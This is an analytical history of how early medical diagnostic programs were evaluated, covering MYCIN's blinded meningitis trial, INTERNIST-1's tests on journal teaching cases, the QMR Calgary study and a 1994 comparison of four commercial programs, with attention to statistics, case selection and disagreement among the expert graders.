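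In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's improvised arithmetic depended on the exact certainty factors in its rules. They rounded all the factors to coarser scales and reran the ten cases from the meningitis trial. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only three. The Leeds program, by contrast, had become significantly worse when its builders replaced counted frequencies with doctors' estimates. MYCIN's prescriptions held up better largely because one antibiotic can kill many kinds of bacteria, so a program can be wrong about the cause and still prescribe well. A trial scored on prescriptions, as the meningitis trial was, therefore gives only weak evidence about how well a program diagnoses.

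*Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* (Clancey, 1977) describes the separate procedure that chose the drugs. The procedure first sorted the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices, taking into account laboratory results on which drugs the patient's organisms resisted. It then tried combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, two first-choice drugs, a first choice with a second choice, and so on. It rejected any combination that failed to cover all the likely organisms, contained two drugs of the same class, or was unsuitable for the patient because of, for example, an allergy or pregnancy. MYCIN recommended the first combination that passed. For the 34-year-old man, it had four bacteria to cover and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated from his weight.

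### The blinded trial

MYCIN's two earlier evaluations had each covered 15 patients with bacteremia (bacteria in the blood). For the second, in the mid-1970s, the developers refined the rules considerably and recruited ten specialists to grade the program, five from Stanford and five from elsewhere. Approval stayed at about 75%, short of the 90% the developers wanted before anyone used the program on patients. But the specialists knew they were grading a computer and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment, so nobody could tell how much of the shortfall came from flaws in MYCIN.

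In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) reported the trial they designed to settle the matter. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version of the same article, gives the details. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten diagnostically challenging patients with infectious meningitis from old charts at a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The ten had to include at least one case each of viral, tuberculous, fungal and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three could be viral. The bacterial cases had to include one in which a stain of the spinal fluid had shown organisms and one in which it had not.

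For each patient, the researchers compiled a summary of the history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course up to the point of treatment. They entered only information from the summaries into MYCIN and did not modify the program. They gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a senior fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student. These eight could consult any books and take as long as they wanted, so they were a stronger comparison than doctors answering from memory. The tenth prescription was the treatment the patient had received from the county hospital doctors, who were the only prescribers to have seen the patients.

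Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case, they wrote down their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format. This produced 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber.

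| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators approved (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
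| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best of the five specialists by two ratings out of 80, so they would have tied if the evaluators had changed two ratings. Because the five averaged 55.5%, a summary of the trial could also truthfully report that MYCIN beat Stanford's infectious disease faculty by almost ten percentage points.

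The evaluators were too inconsistent for a gap of two ratings to mean anything. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalyzed the data, and *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the results. In 15 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to the one they had just recommended. In 22 others, an evaluator gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. These 37 faulty ratings average nearly four per prescriber. The developers suspected that some evaluators had been reacting to the doses, which they were supposed to ignore.

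MYCIN and the county hospital doctors each won approval from a majority of the evaluators in seven of the ten cases. Unlike MYCIN, the doctors did so by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They used two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra antibiotics have side effects and can lead to further infections, but this was not necessarily bad practice, because a doctor can stop them once the laboratory identifies the organism.

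MYCIN lost its three cases for the opposite reason. Each time it recommended penicillin alone, as one would expect from a procedure that tries single drugs first, but at least half of the evaluators wanted a second drug or a different pair. In one of these cases, of meningococcal meningitis, four of the eight evaluators also chose penicillin alone. One more vote would have given MYCIN a majority and put it ahead of the county hospital.

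### What the significance test compared

Yu and colleagues reported a significant difference among the prescribers (*F* = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, *p* < 0.01). An *F* test compares the spread between the prescribers' average scores with the spread of scores within each prescriber. A small *p* value is evidence against the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten equally. The student's 30% is strong evidence against that hypothesis even without MYCIN's score. To find out whether MYCIN was better than the best specialist, one would have to compare the two directly. Yu and colleagues name a suitable follow-up test for individual differences but give no result from it.

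The degrees of freedom also show what the researchers counted as an observation. The second number equals the number of observations minus the number of groups. There were ten groups, so 70 implies 80 observations, or eight for each prescriber. Only the evaluators numbered eight, so each observation must have been one evaluator's overall score for one prescriber across all ten cases. If the researchers had used one score per case for each prescriber, they would have had 100 observations and 90 degrees of freedom.

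The test treats the evaluators as a sample from a larger population of specialists and the ten patients as fixed. The result suggests that another panel would also have found differences among these prescribers on these cases. It does not show whether the differences would persist with ten other patients, which a hospital considering the program would want to know.

The last column of the table shows seven failures to cover a treatable organism, five of them with one patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. Only five prescribers had any failures, so each of them must have missed this patient, and the other two failures must both be the student's. Without that patient, the two specialists, the fellow and the resident who each had a failure would have had none, like MYCIN. Ten cases without a miss are also far too few to show that misses are rare.

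The majority-approval results are no more secure when cases are the unit of analysis. If the ten patients had been a random sample, MYCIN's seven successes would be compatible with a true approval rate from about 35% to 93%, and the best specialist's five with a rate from about 19% to 81%. More evaluators would not have narrowed these ranges.

### Specialists grading specialists

The second weakness was the reference standard. The measure of correctness was the evaluators' approval, and they often disapproved of each other's choices.

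Letsinger put the evaluators' rate of agreement with each other at 59%. The evaluators accepted the prescription in 428 of their 800 ratings, or 53.5%, and two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree 50% of the time (0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50). The evaluators' agreement was therefore only about nine percentage points better than chance. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, the panel did not reach a two-thirds majority for or against.

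Letsinger looked for a simple cause of the disagreement that could be corrected for, but found that the specialists just had different opinions about what to prescribe. The disagreement was spread evenly across cases and prescribers, so the researchers could not have removed most of it by setting a few aside. Differences in leniency between evaluators explained almost none of it, so adjusting their scores would not have helped much either. Evaluators had a slight tendency to fall into groups that thought alike, but this accounted for little of the disagreement.

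The ratings had some value, since the student came last and the resident scored below all but one of the specialists. A panel with no common standard would have produced that order only by luck. The MYCIN panel could distinguish a student from a professor, but not the best two or three prescribers from each other.

Letsinger also matched the evaluators' own recommendations to prescriptions on the list where possible, and used the other evaluators' ratings of those prescriptions as grades. The eight outside specialists averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. (This may be where the developers got their remark that even specialists get only 70–80%, since nobody on the Stanford faculty scored above 62.5%.) So MYCIN was superhuman compared with the nine people whose prescriptions were on the list, but not compared with the specialists who graded them.

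The comparison favors the evaluators, though. The instructions told them to write down their own treatment before turning the page to see the other ten, but nobody could enforce this, and a glance at the list might have reminded them of a good option. Nine of their 80 recommendations matched nothing on the list and went ungraded, and unusual choices like these would probably have scored badly. Four specialists may therefore not really have been better than MYCIN, but the trial can't show that MYCIN was better than them either.

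*Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, draws the fairly modest conclusion that outside experts had disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's specialists. The data support this, at least for the ten cases.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Yu and colleagues knew that ten cases were few, but each evaluator had to study ten complicated histories and judge 100 prescriptions. In the earlier bacteremia study, some specialists had taken more than a year to return their forms. The researchers argued that with so few cases, it was better to choose varied and difficult ones, because ten consecutive patients might have had much the same kind of meningitis, in which case the trial would not have challenged either MYCIN or the doctors. They added that the program had performed competently in several hundred other cases, though these were not blinded comparisons.

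This is a good argument if the question is whether the program can handle difficult meningitis, since everybody would have scored well on an easy test. But the 65% is then an examination score, and nobody can convert it into a success rate for the patients a hospital normally sees. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the cases as "randomly selected, hard cases", but they were not selected randomly in any sense that would allow that conversion.

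The choice of hard cases may also have favored the program. Yu and colleagues said it succeeded partly because it always checked for a rare disease once someone had entered the rules for it. They quoted a maxim among physicians that one has to think of a disease to recognize it. In the tuberculosis case, half the prescribers, including the top-scoring specialist, chose drugs that would not have worked or gave none. Requiring the set to include tuberculosis and a fungal infection gave a program with a complete checklist more chances to outperform physicians than a month of ordinary admissions would have. But Yu and colleagues also expected evaluators to agree more about routine cases, and that agreement might have raised MYCIN's score along with everyone else's.

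The selection rule also meant that all ten patients had infectious meningitis, a consequence the researchers did not discuss. The trial included no patients who turned out to have something else, such as a bleed in the brain, though a doctor on a ward must deal with them too.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The developers had planned from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards. They never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge base in 1978, the year before the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the trial.

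*Major Lessons from This Work* gives a long list of reasons. A consultation usually required answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number rose whenever the developers added knowledge. Doctors had to type the answers, which few wanted to do, and they could not enter the fact they thought most important until the program prompted them for it. Much of what they typed was already stored on other computers in the same building. The developers considered running cables between the machines but decided that a research program did not justify the cost and effort. A doctor treating a difficult infection could simply phone a specialist and discuss the case.

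Hardware was another obstacle. MYCIN ran only in Interlisp, a programming language for research computers that wards and doctors' offices did not have. Moving it to smaller machines would have meant rewriting a large and complex program, which the researchers had little motivation to do. Cheaper machines that could run Interlisp appeared within a few years, but the developers still considered them too expensive for a program that covered only meningitis and bacteremia.

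The project also ran short of money. Clinical funding agencies wanted finished programs they could send to hospitals, and seemed to think that copying textbook sentences into rules could produce medical expertise. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the AI side of the project still had funding. By 1977, the medical collaborators were moving on.

Some of these obstacles were specific to the 1970s. A hospital today could draw most of the answers MYCIN needed from its electronic records. But the developers also came to think they had misjudged what doctors wanted. They had good evidence that physicians often chose the wrong antibiotics, and had assumed that a program that chose better ones would spread by itself, a belief they later called naive. Doctors in their own teaching hospital either did not need the help or did not want it, and the developers had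 little daily contact with the doctors outside universities who might have needed it more. Physicians they surveyed said they would not accept advice without an explanation, partly because they would be legally responsible for acting on it. MYCIN could print its rules, but the rules often left out the medical reasons behind them.

The blinded trial could not have revealed any of these problems, because researchers had prepared the summaries and run the program. No busy doctor had to decide whether the advice was worth typing 50 answers.

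### McCarthy's cholera patient

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, gave the classic example of brittleness in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid through diarrhea, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

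McCarthy's idea of brittleness included a program's failure to recognize its own limits. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. Its rules did not represent the purpose of killing the bacteria, which was to keep the patient alive.

McCarthy's cholera example falls outside MYCIN's intended use, because its developers built it to choose antibiotics for meningitis and infections of the blood, and cholera is an infection of the gut. Even so, by McCarthy's own account, MYCIN chose an antibiotic that works against cholera, which was a reasonable answer to the question it was designed for. Patients with meningitis also need care that MYCIN never recommended, and nobody counted this against it in the trial. McCarthy acknowledged that a doctor would know to treat a cholera patient's dehydration. He also accepted that MYCIN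 did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limitations, and that it performed about as well as experts when people used it as intended.

The cholera example is therefore weak evidence that MYCIN gave bad advice within its field, but a much better criticism of how the program behaved at the edge of that field. MYCIN listed 120 organisms, but its rules linked only 25 of them to evidence. It handled the others through tables or earlier laboratory cultures. If a user entered an organism that was not on the list, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program displayed a message that it did not recognize the response. This was unhelpful but safe, because the doctor knew to look elsewhere. Cholera was evidently on the list, so the program printed a prescription in the same form as it would for meningitis, with no warning that the most important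 part of the treatment was missing.

How dangerous that is depends on who uses the program. McCarthy also got MYCIN to accept a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient, which the developers described as malicious. But they admitted that users without medical training, including one of the developers, had made similar errors out of ignorance. McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors to run on their own small computers. Some thought it would be, if someone kept the knowledge up to date. Others thought the program was far from ready because it could not detect when a case was beyond its abilities. McCarthy suspected that the second group was underestimating doctors, because programmers tend to assume that their users are stupid.

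Neither the trial nor the cholera example can settle that disagreement, because it depends on how often doctors would have consulted MYCIN about patients it was not built for, and whether they would have noticed. The Leeds trial had included a few patients whose diseases were not on the program's list, but the MYCIN trial had none, and McCarthy's cholera patient was invented. To measure how often this would happen, the developers would have had to put the program on a ward and record every case that doctors brought to it.

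## INTERNIST-1 and the New England Journal's teaching cases, 1982

Jack Myers, a physician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, designed INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s to diagnose any disease in internal medicine, the specialty that deals with the non-surgical diseases of adults. Its broad scope was meant to avoid a problem with programs limited to one kind of illness, which are eventually used on patients with another. In its builders' test, INTERNIST-1 made fewer correct diagnoses than the doctors it was compared with, unlike the Leeds program and MYCIN.

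Myers had a national reputation for solving difficult cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he says he started the project because internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to remember, and because busy doctors often knew the facts about an unusual disease but failed to think of it. To show Pople how a diagnostician reasons, Myers worked through dozens of clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), explaining every step, and Pople wrote a program to imitate the process. The first version contained so much anatomy and physiology that it ran very slowly and often got stuck in loops, so they replaced it with a simpler one that scored diseases.

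### How the program scored diseases

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives the best account of the finished program. By then the knowledge base held profiles of more than 500 diseases and had taken 15 person-years to build. Each profile listed the findings associated with a disease, meaning symptoms, signs, test results and background facts, from a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550. Medical students and other volunteers drafted the profiles, typically spending two to four weeks and reading 50 to 250 articles on each disease. They included a finding only if two separate groups of doctors had reported it, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010).

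Every finding in a profile had two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Miller compares them to positive predictive value and sensitivity. The frequencies came from published series of patients, but the evoking strengths were mostly the judgements of Myers and other senior clinicians. Each finding also had an import, which didn't depend on the disease and measured how much the finding needed an explanation in any patient. A massively enlarged spleen had an import of 5, and loss of appetite had 1.

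The program converted these numbers into points:

| Number | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a 50-year-old man has a long history of alcoholism, jaundice, fever, small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin, and a moderately raised liver enzyme. His liver is not tender, but his spleen is massively enlarged. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, the alcoholism, the blood vessels and the enzyme each have an evoking strength of 2, which together adds 30 points. Jaundice adds 4, and fever, his age and his sex add 1 each, for a total of 37. Tenderness over the liver has a frequency of 4, so its absence subtracts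 15 points. The enlarged spleen is not in the profile, which subtracts another 40 and gives alcoholic hepatitis a final score of −18.

The man may well have alcoholic hepatitis and something else that enlarged his spleen, so the program had to distinguish diseases that were rival explanations from those that could occur together. It treated two diseases as competitors if one of them explained no finding that the other didn't also explain. Alcoholic hepatitis explains every finding except the enlarged spleen, so a disease that explains only the jaundice and the fever is a competitor. A disease that explains the spleen but not the jaundice isn't a competitor, because each disease explains something that the other doesn't.

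The program concluded a diagnosis immediately if the leading disease had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, whatever its total score. That margin was slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Otherwise, the program asked questions. If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it looked for findings that would confirm the leading disease. If the gap was smaller, it tried to distinguish between the leading diseases or, when there were many, to eliminate several. It asked about the patient's history and examination before requesting expensive or risky tests.

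After the program made a diagnosis, it crossed off every finding that the disease could explain. It then gave bonus points to diseases linked to the first one, such as its known complications, and started again with the remaining findings. The program could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted.

### The trial on cases from 1969

Miller and colleagues tested the program on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital that had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had already used many of the journal's cases to develop and correct the program, so they chose cases from 1969, a year they had not drawn on. They did not change the knowledge base during the trial, and they entered only the findings given to the case discussant, the expert at the conference. They compared the program's diagnoses with those of the discussants and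 the hospital clinicians.

The 19 cases in the trial had 43 major diagnoses, or diseases central to the patient's problem. An answer could be definitive or tentative. A tentative answer was a list of possible diseases, and it counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
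| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Correct, total (of 43) | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diseases named | 11 | 13 | 13 |

Chance could easily explain the gap of three diagnoses between the program and the hospital clinicians. The gap of ten between the program and the discussants is harder to attribute to chance, although the diagnoses came from only 19 patients. The result was still impressive for a program that covered all of internal medicine by adding up points. The cases were also hard for people, since the clinicians, the discussant or both missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed.

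INTERNIST-1 named the fewest wrong diseases, but it also named the fewest diseases overall, so the lower count is not good evidence that it was more careful than the doctors. It was right about 25 of the 36 diseases it named (69%), a similar share to the clinicians' 28 of 41 (68%) and the discussants' 35 of 48 (73%).

The published sample session raises another doubt about the count of wrong diseases. In this case, also from 1969, the user entered 50 findings that a woman with liver disease had and 15 that she did not. The program correctly concluded that she had chronic active hepatitis and two of its complications. The researchers then stopped it because it had covered all the relevant major diagnoses. Otherwise, it would have gone on to look for causes of her arthritis and pleurisy, and it might have named a wrong disease. If the researchers ended the scored runs in the same way, they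 prevented some errors by using their knowledge of the answers, which a doctor with a new patient would not have.

### The 23 cases left out

The researchers started with 42 consecutive cases. Before entering any of them, they read the final diagnoses and dropped the 23 cases in which at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base.

They gave sensible reasons for the rule. The program could not reach a diagnosis that it did not contain, so they thought a case with such a diagnosis would be an unfair test. The knowledge base was unfinished, and the missing diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the ones they kept. They also showed that the number of excluded cases was about what one would expect. They estimated that the program covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three, the chance that all are covered is at most 0.75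 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, and they had kept 45% of the cases.

The rule makes sense for testing the method of reasoning, since a missing profile could be added later. But a doctor deciding whether to use the program in 1982 would have needed to know how it did on all 42 cases. Each of the 23 excluded cases had at least one major diagnosis for which the program had no profile. Even without mistakes, it could have found every major diagnosis in only 19 of the 42 cases. The true number must have been lower, because it missed 18 diagnoses in those 19 cases.

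If the program covered 70–75% of major diagnoses and found 58% of those it covered, it would have found roughly 41–44% of all major diagnoses in an unselected set of CPCs. This estimate is probably too high, because when a patient has one disease the program covers and one it doesn't, the findings from the second remain unexplained and can lead the program to a wrong diagnosis.

The rule also favored patients with fewer diseases. If the program covers three quarters of diagnoses, a case with one major diagnosis has a 75% chance of getting into the trial, while a case with four has a 32% chance. So even if the excluded diseases were no harder than the others, as the researchers said, the excluded patients could still have been more complicated.

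De Dombal's group at Leeds had done the opposite, counting all eight patients with unlisted diseases as failures. A doctor can't apply the Pittsburgh rule in practice because it requires knowing the diagnosis first.

Miller and colleagues wrote that the trial's purpose was to show the program's strengths and weaknesses and to give a rough estimate of its ability. They had chosen CPCs because the cases were difficult and had enough detail for a computer to analyze, but they wrote that nobody should use CPCs to validate a program for clinical use. They next wanted a trial on new patients that would compare the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient.

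Their warning deserves to be taken seriously, including for the language models that researchers have since tested on CPCs. Editors pick these cases because they make good puzzles, so the mix of diseases bears little relation to that in a clinic. By the time a case reaches print, doctors have also done most of the useful tests, and someone has organized the results into a summary. Much of diagnosis is deciding what to ask and which tests to order, and a finished case measures little of that.

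### Why the program failed

INTERNIST-1's most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program concluded that a patient had a disease, it counted any finding in that disease's profile as explained, but the profiles mixed the effects of a disease with the conditions that lead to it. One patient had hepatic encephalopathy (brain disturbance caused by a failing liver) and low blood potassium. The profile included low potassium because it can bring on encephalopathy. The program therefore treated the low potassium as explained when it should have searched for its cause.

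The program also could not take into account the order in which symptoms appeared. In Miller's example, a patient with appendicitis has pain around the navel, then pain in the lower right abdomen some hours later, then fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation, may have had the lower right pain and fever for a long time before any pain around the navel. A doctor would notice the difference immediately, but INTERNIST-1 received the same list of findings for both patients, except that the user would enter the pain as "acute" for one and "chronic" for the other.

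Its knowledge of anatomy was equally limited. In another case, the program could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it wrongly diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis. It failed in two more ways because it could not represent severity, one involving a low potassium level and the other the extent of inflammation in the blood vessels.

These gaps mattered more in INTERNIST-1 than they would have in a narrower program. The Leeds trial admitted only patients with abdominal pain that had begun within the past week, so its entry rules had already settled some questions about time and place. A program for all of internal medicine has to tell a week-old illness from a ten-year-old one by itself. Adding 500 profiles gave INTERNIST-1 many more possible answers but not the concepts it needed to choose between them.

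Like the Leeds program and MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 also counted related evidence twice. Patients with a high level of one form of bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine too. The alcoholic hepatitis profile gives each finding 10 points, so what is largely one fact earns 20. Miller and colleagues noted that this gave an unfair advantage to the most common explanation for a set of findings. They proposed adding a layer of bodily processes between diseases and findings, so that both bilirubin results would support a single abnormal process, which would then support the disease.

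Pople began a successor, CADUCEUS, to deal with time, anatomy and severity. Its profiles needed far more detail than the old ones, and the medical literature rarely described the course of a disease in a standard form. Myers eventually pointed out that the first knowledge base had taken him a decade and that the second would take far longer than he could give. In the mid-1980s the project split. Pople continued with the new methods, while Myers and Miller kept the old knowledge base and looked for a different way to use it.

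### The "Greek Oracle"

A full INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The user had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type in the findings and wait while the program processed them. Only people with an account on one research computer at Stanford could run it.

Miller came to think that speed and access were not the only problems. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers' overambitious model of how a program should help had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. In this model, the doctor gives the program all the patient's findings and waits for the answer, as a Greek might have consulted the oracle at Delphi.

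The argument against the model is that doctors usually need help with only part of a diagnosis. According to Miller's history, few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult patient. In a chapter of Berner's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2016), Miller adds that they usually complete part of the diagnosis before they get stuck, and can usually finish it once they overcome that difficulty. They might want to know which diseases could cause two odd findings together, or which test would best distinguish two remaining candidates. A program that only solves whole cases makes them spend an hour on parts they have already solved.

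If this is right, trials like the one in 1982 set the wrong task. They gave the program a complete case and asked it for all the diagnoses, which practicing doctors rarely need. In a 2002 lecture, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller instead set the goal of having the doctor and the program together do better than either could alone.

This conclusion was arguably convenient for people whose program had just lost to the experts, since it's easier to call a program an assistant than to make it a better diagnostician. But the argument does not depend on the program being inaccurate, because even a perfectly accurate program would have been of little use to a doctor who did not have 90 minutes to consult it.

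A more serious difficulty, which the Leeds program also faced, is that the doctor must know when to ask for help. In the same chapter, Miller describes research on clinicians' information needs, some of which they do not recognize. An oracle that reviewed every patient could in principle catch mistakes that doctors had not noticed, if nobody had to type in the cases. Miller (1994) reported as common wisdom that diagnostic programs were most likely to succeed where hospital computers already collected the patient's data. The argument against the oracle is therefore strongest for the programs of that time, which needed a lot of typing and were less accurate than the best doctors.

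### Quick Medical Reference in use

The new program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a desktop computer and used the old knowledge base in several ways. At its simplest it was an electronic textbook that could list the findings of a disease or the diseases that resembled it. It could also combine a few findings and rank the possible causes. Given fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anemia, it quickly ranked 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. Users could also have it critique their own diagnosis or run a full consultation in the old style.

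In the mid-1990s, researchers in Calgary tested QMR on patients from an ordinary teaching ward instead of published cases. They screened the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients and found 154 who had come in with an undiagnosed illness of less than six months and left with a firm diagnosis. Without knowing the final diagnoses, two physicians who knew the program but were not expert users independently entered the information available when each patient was referred. The researchers counted a case as a success if the correct diagnosis was among the program's first five.

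The first physician succeeded in 62 cases (40%) and the second in 56 (36%), about the same rate as QMR had achieved in a 1994 comparison of commercial programs. The right disease was first on the list in 23% of cases and somewhere on it in 65%, but some lists had more than 150 entries. For a woman with fever, abdominal pain and an abscess near the ovary, the abscess was number 156. But QMR ranked a rare bacterial infection of the chest first. For a diabetic man with a bloodstream infection, it listed 85 possibilities, none of them right, although the researchers thought a clinician would have recognized the signs of infection immediately.

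Missing diseases were a much smaller problem here than in the 1982 trial. The knowledge base included the right diagnosis for 137 of the 154 patients (89%), partly because it had grown and partly because common diseases turned up repeatedly, such as blood clots in the lungs, with 12 cases. Leaving out the other 17 patients would have raised the success rates only to 45% and 41%. Of the first physician's 92 failures, 75 involved diseases that were already in the knowledge base, so adding more diseases could not have fixed most of the errors.

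Another researcher had given QMR the full results of the work-up for 27 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it listed the right diagnosis among its first five in 93% of them. The Calgary physicians entered only what was known at referral, when a doctor is most likely to want help. The two studies differed in both their patients and the amount of information entered, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. Someone who had seen only the CPC result would have expected more than twice the success rate the Calgary physicians got.

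The Calgary study had no group of doctors working without the program, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse than 40%. The physicians also used QMR as an oracle, entering the findings and taking its list without the back-and-forth that Miller and Masarie had in mind. The researchers said that interactive use should be tested.

Masarie left the university in 1990 to start a company that sold QMR, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and the program is no longer on the market. Miller blames a lack of training for buyers. When the developers gave away early copies at medical meetings, they found that even very capable doctors needed more than an hour's lecture. They had to sit down with an experienced user and work on problems of their own. Poor training may well have contributed, but if QMR left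 the right disease out of its first five suggestions for about six patients in ten, some well-trained doctors probably stopped using it too.

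## Four commercial programs on 105 cases, 1994–1999

By the early 1990s a doctor could buy any of several programs for diagnosis in internal medicine, but had little evidence to help choose among them. QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, competed with Iliad, Meditel and Massachusetts General Hospital's DXplain. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' theorem, while QMR and DXplain ranked diseases by weighted findings.

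In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) gave all four programs the same test. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded research, shows that they modeled their method on physician certification exams. They expected the three programs in the original plan, DXplain, QMR and Meditel, to perform similarly.

Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult real cases. Each program received the findings in the vocabulary its developer supplied and produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Depending on the program, the list included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. The experts considered only 19% to 37% of the programs' suggestions relevant. They had also listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable for each patient, and on average the programs suggested fewer than half of these.

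More encouragingly, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant. That is a good result against ten specialists working on cases they had written. But it's easier to approve a plausible disease than to think of it unprompted, and a relevant disease may not be the one the patient has. A doctor would also have had to find the two additions in a list that was mostly irrelevant. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the rest.

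Jerome Kassirer, the journal's editor, gave the programs a C in an accompanying editorial. The test was modeled on physicians' examinations, but no physicians took it. The programs were marked against the experts' lists, so we can't tell from the study whether 52% or 71% was better or worse than an ordinary internist would have scored. The cases have remained useful because the researchers never released them. Thirty years later, Goh, Gallo and colleagues used six of them to test doctors working with a language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024).

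### How the choice of measure changed the ranking

No program did best on every measure. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016), a review of 36 articles, gives the share of the experts' diagnoses that each program listed: 39% for Meditel, 38% for DXplain, 30% for QMR and 27% for Iliad. The confidence intervals are about five to seven points wide on each side, so Meditel and DXplain were effectively tied, and so were QMR and Iliad. A buyer who wanted a short list with few irrelevant suggestions might reasonably have ranked the four differently.

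Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, went back to the 105 cases and calculated seven scores for each program on each case:

- whether the program's knowledge base contained the correct diagnosis
- whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the program's list
- whether it appeared in the top ten
- how much of the list was relevant
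- how much of the experts' list the program covered
- whether the program suggested relevant diagnoses that the experts had missed
- how long the list was

For all four programs, the two scores for correct diagnosis were positively correlated, and both were higher when the program covered more of the experts' list. Other relationships differed among programs. For example, the link between a list's length and its relevance varied in strength or direction, so a doctor who had learned to distrust long lists from one program could not assume the same rule worked for another.

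A program was also no more likely to be right on the cases where it produced a longer list. Adding a disease to a list can't remove the right answer, so the likely explanation is that vague findings produced long lists, and cases with vague findings were harder. QMR's very long list for the Calgary woman with an abscess near the ovary fits this pattern. Cutting every list to five entries would still have lost some correct diagnoses. On the 1994 cases, QMR had the right disease somewhere on its list at least 52% of the time, but among its first five suggestions only 35% of the time.

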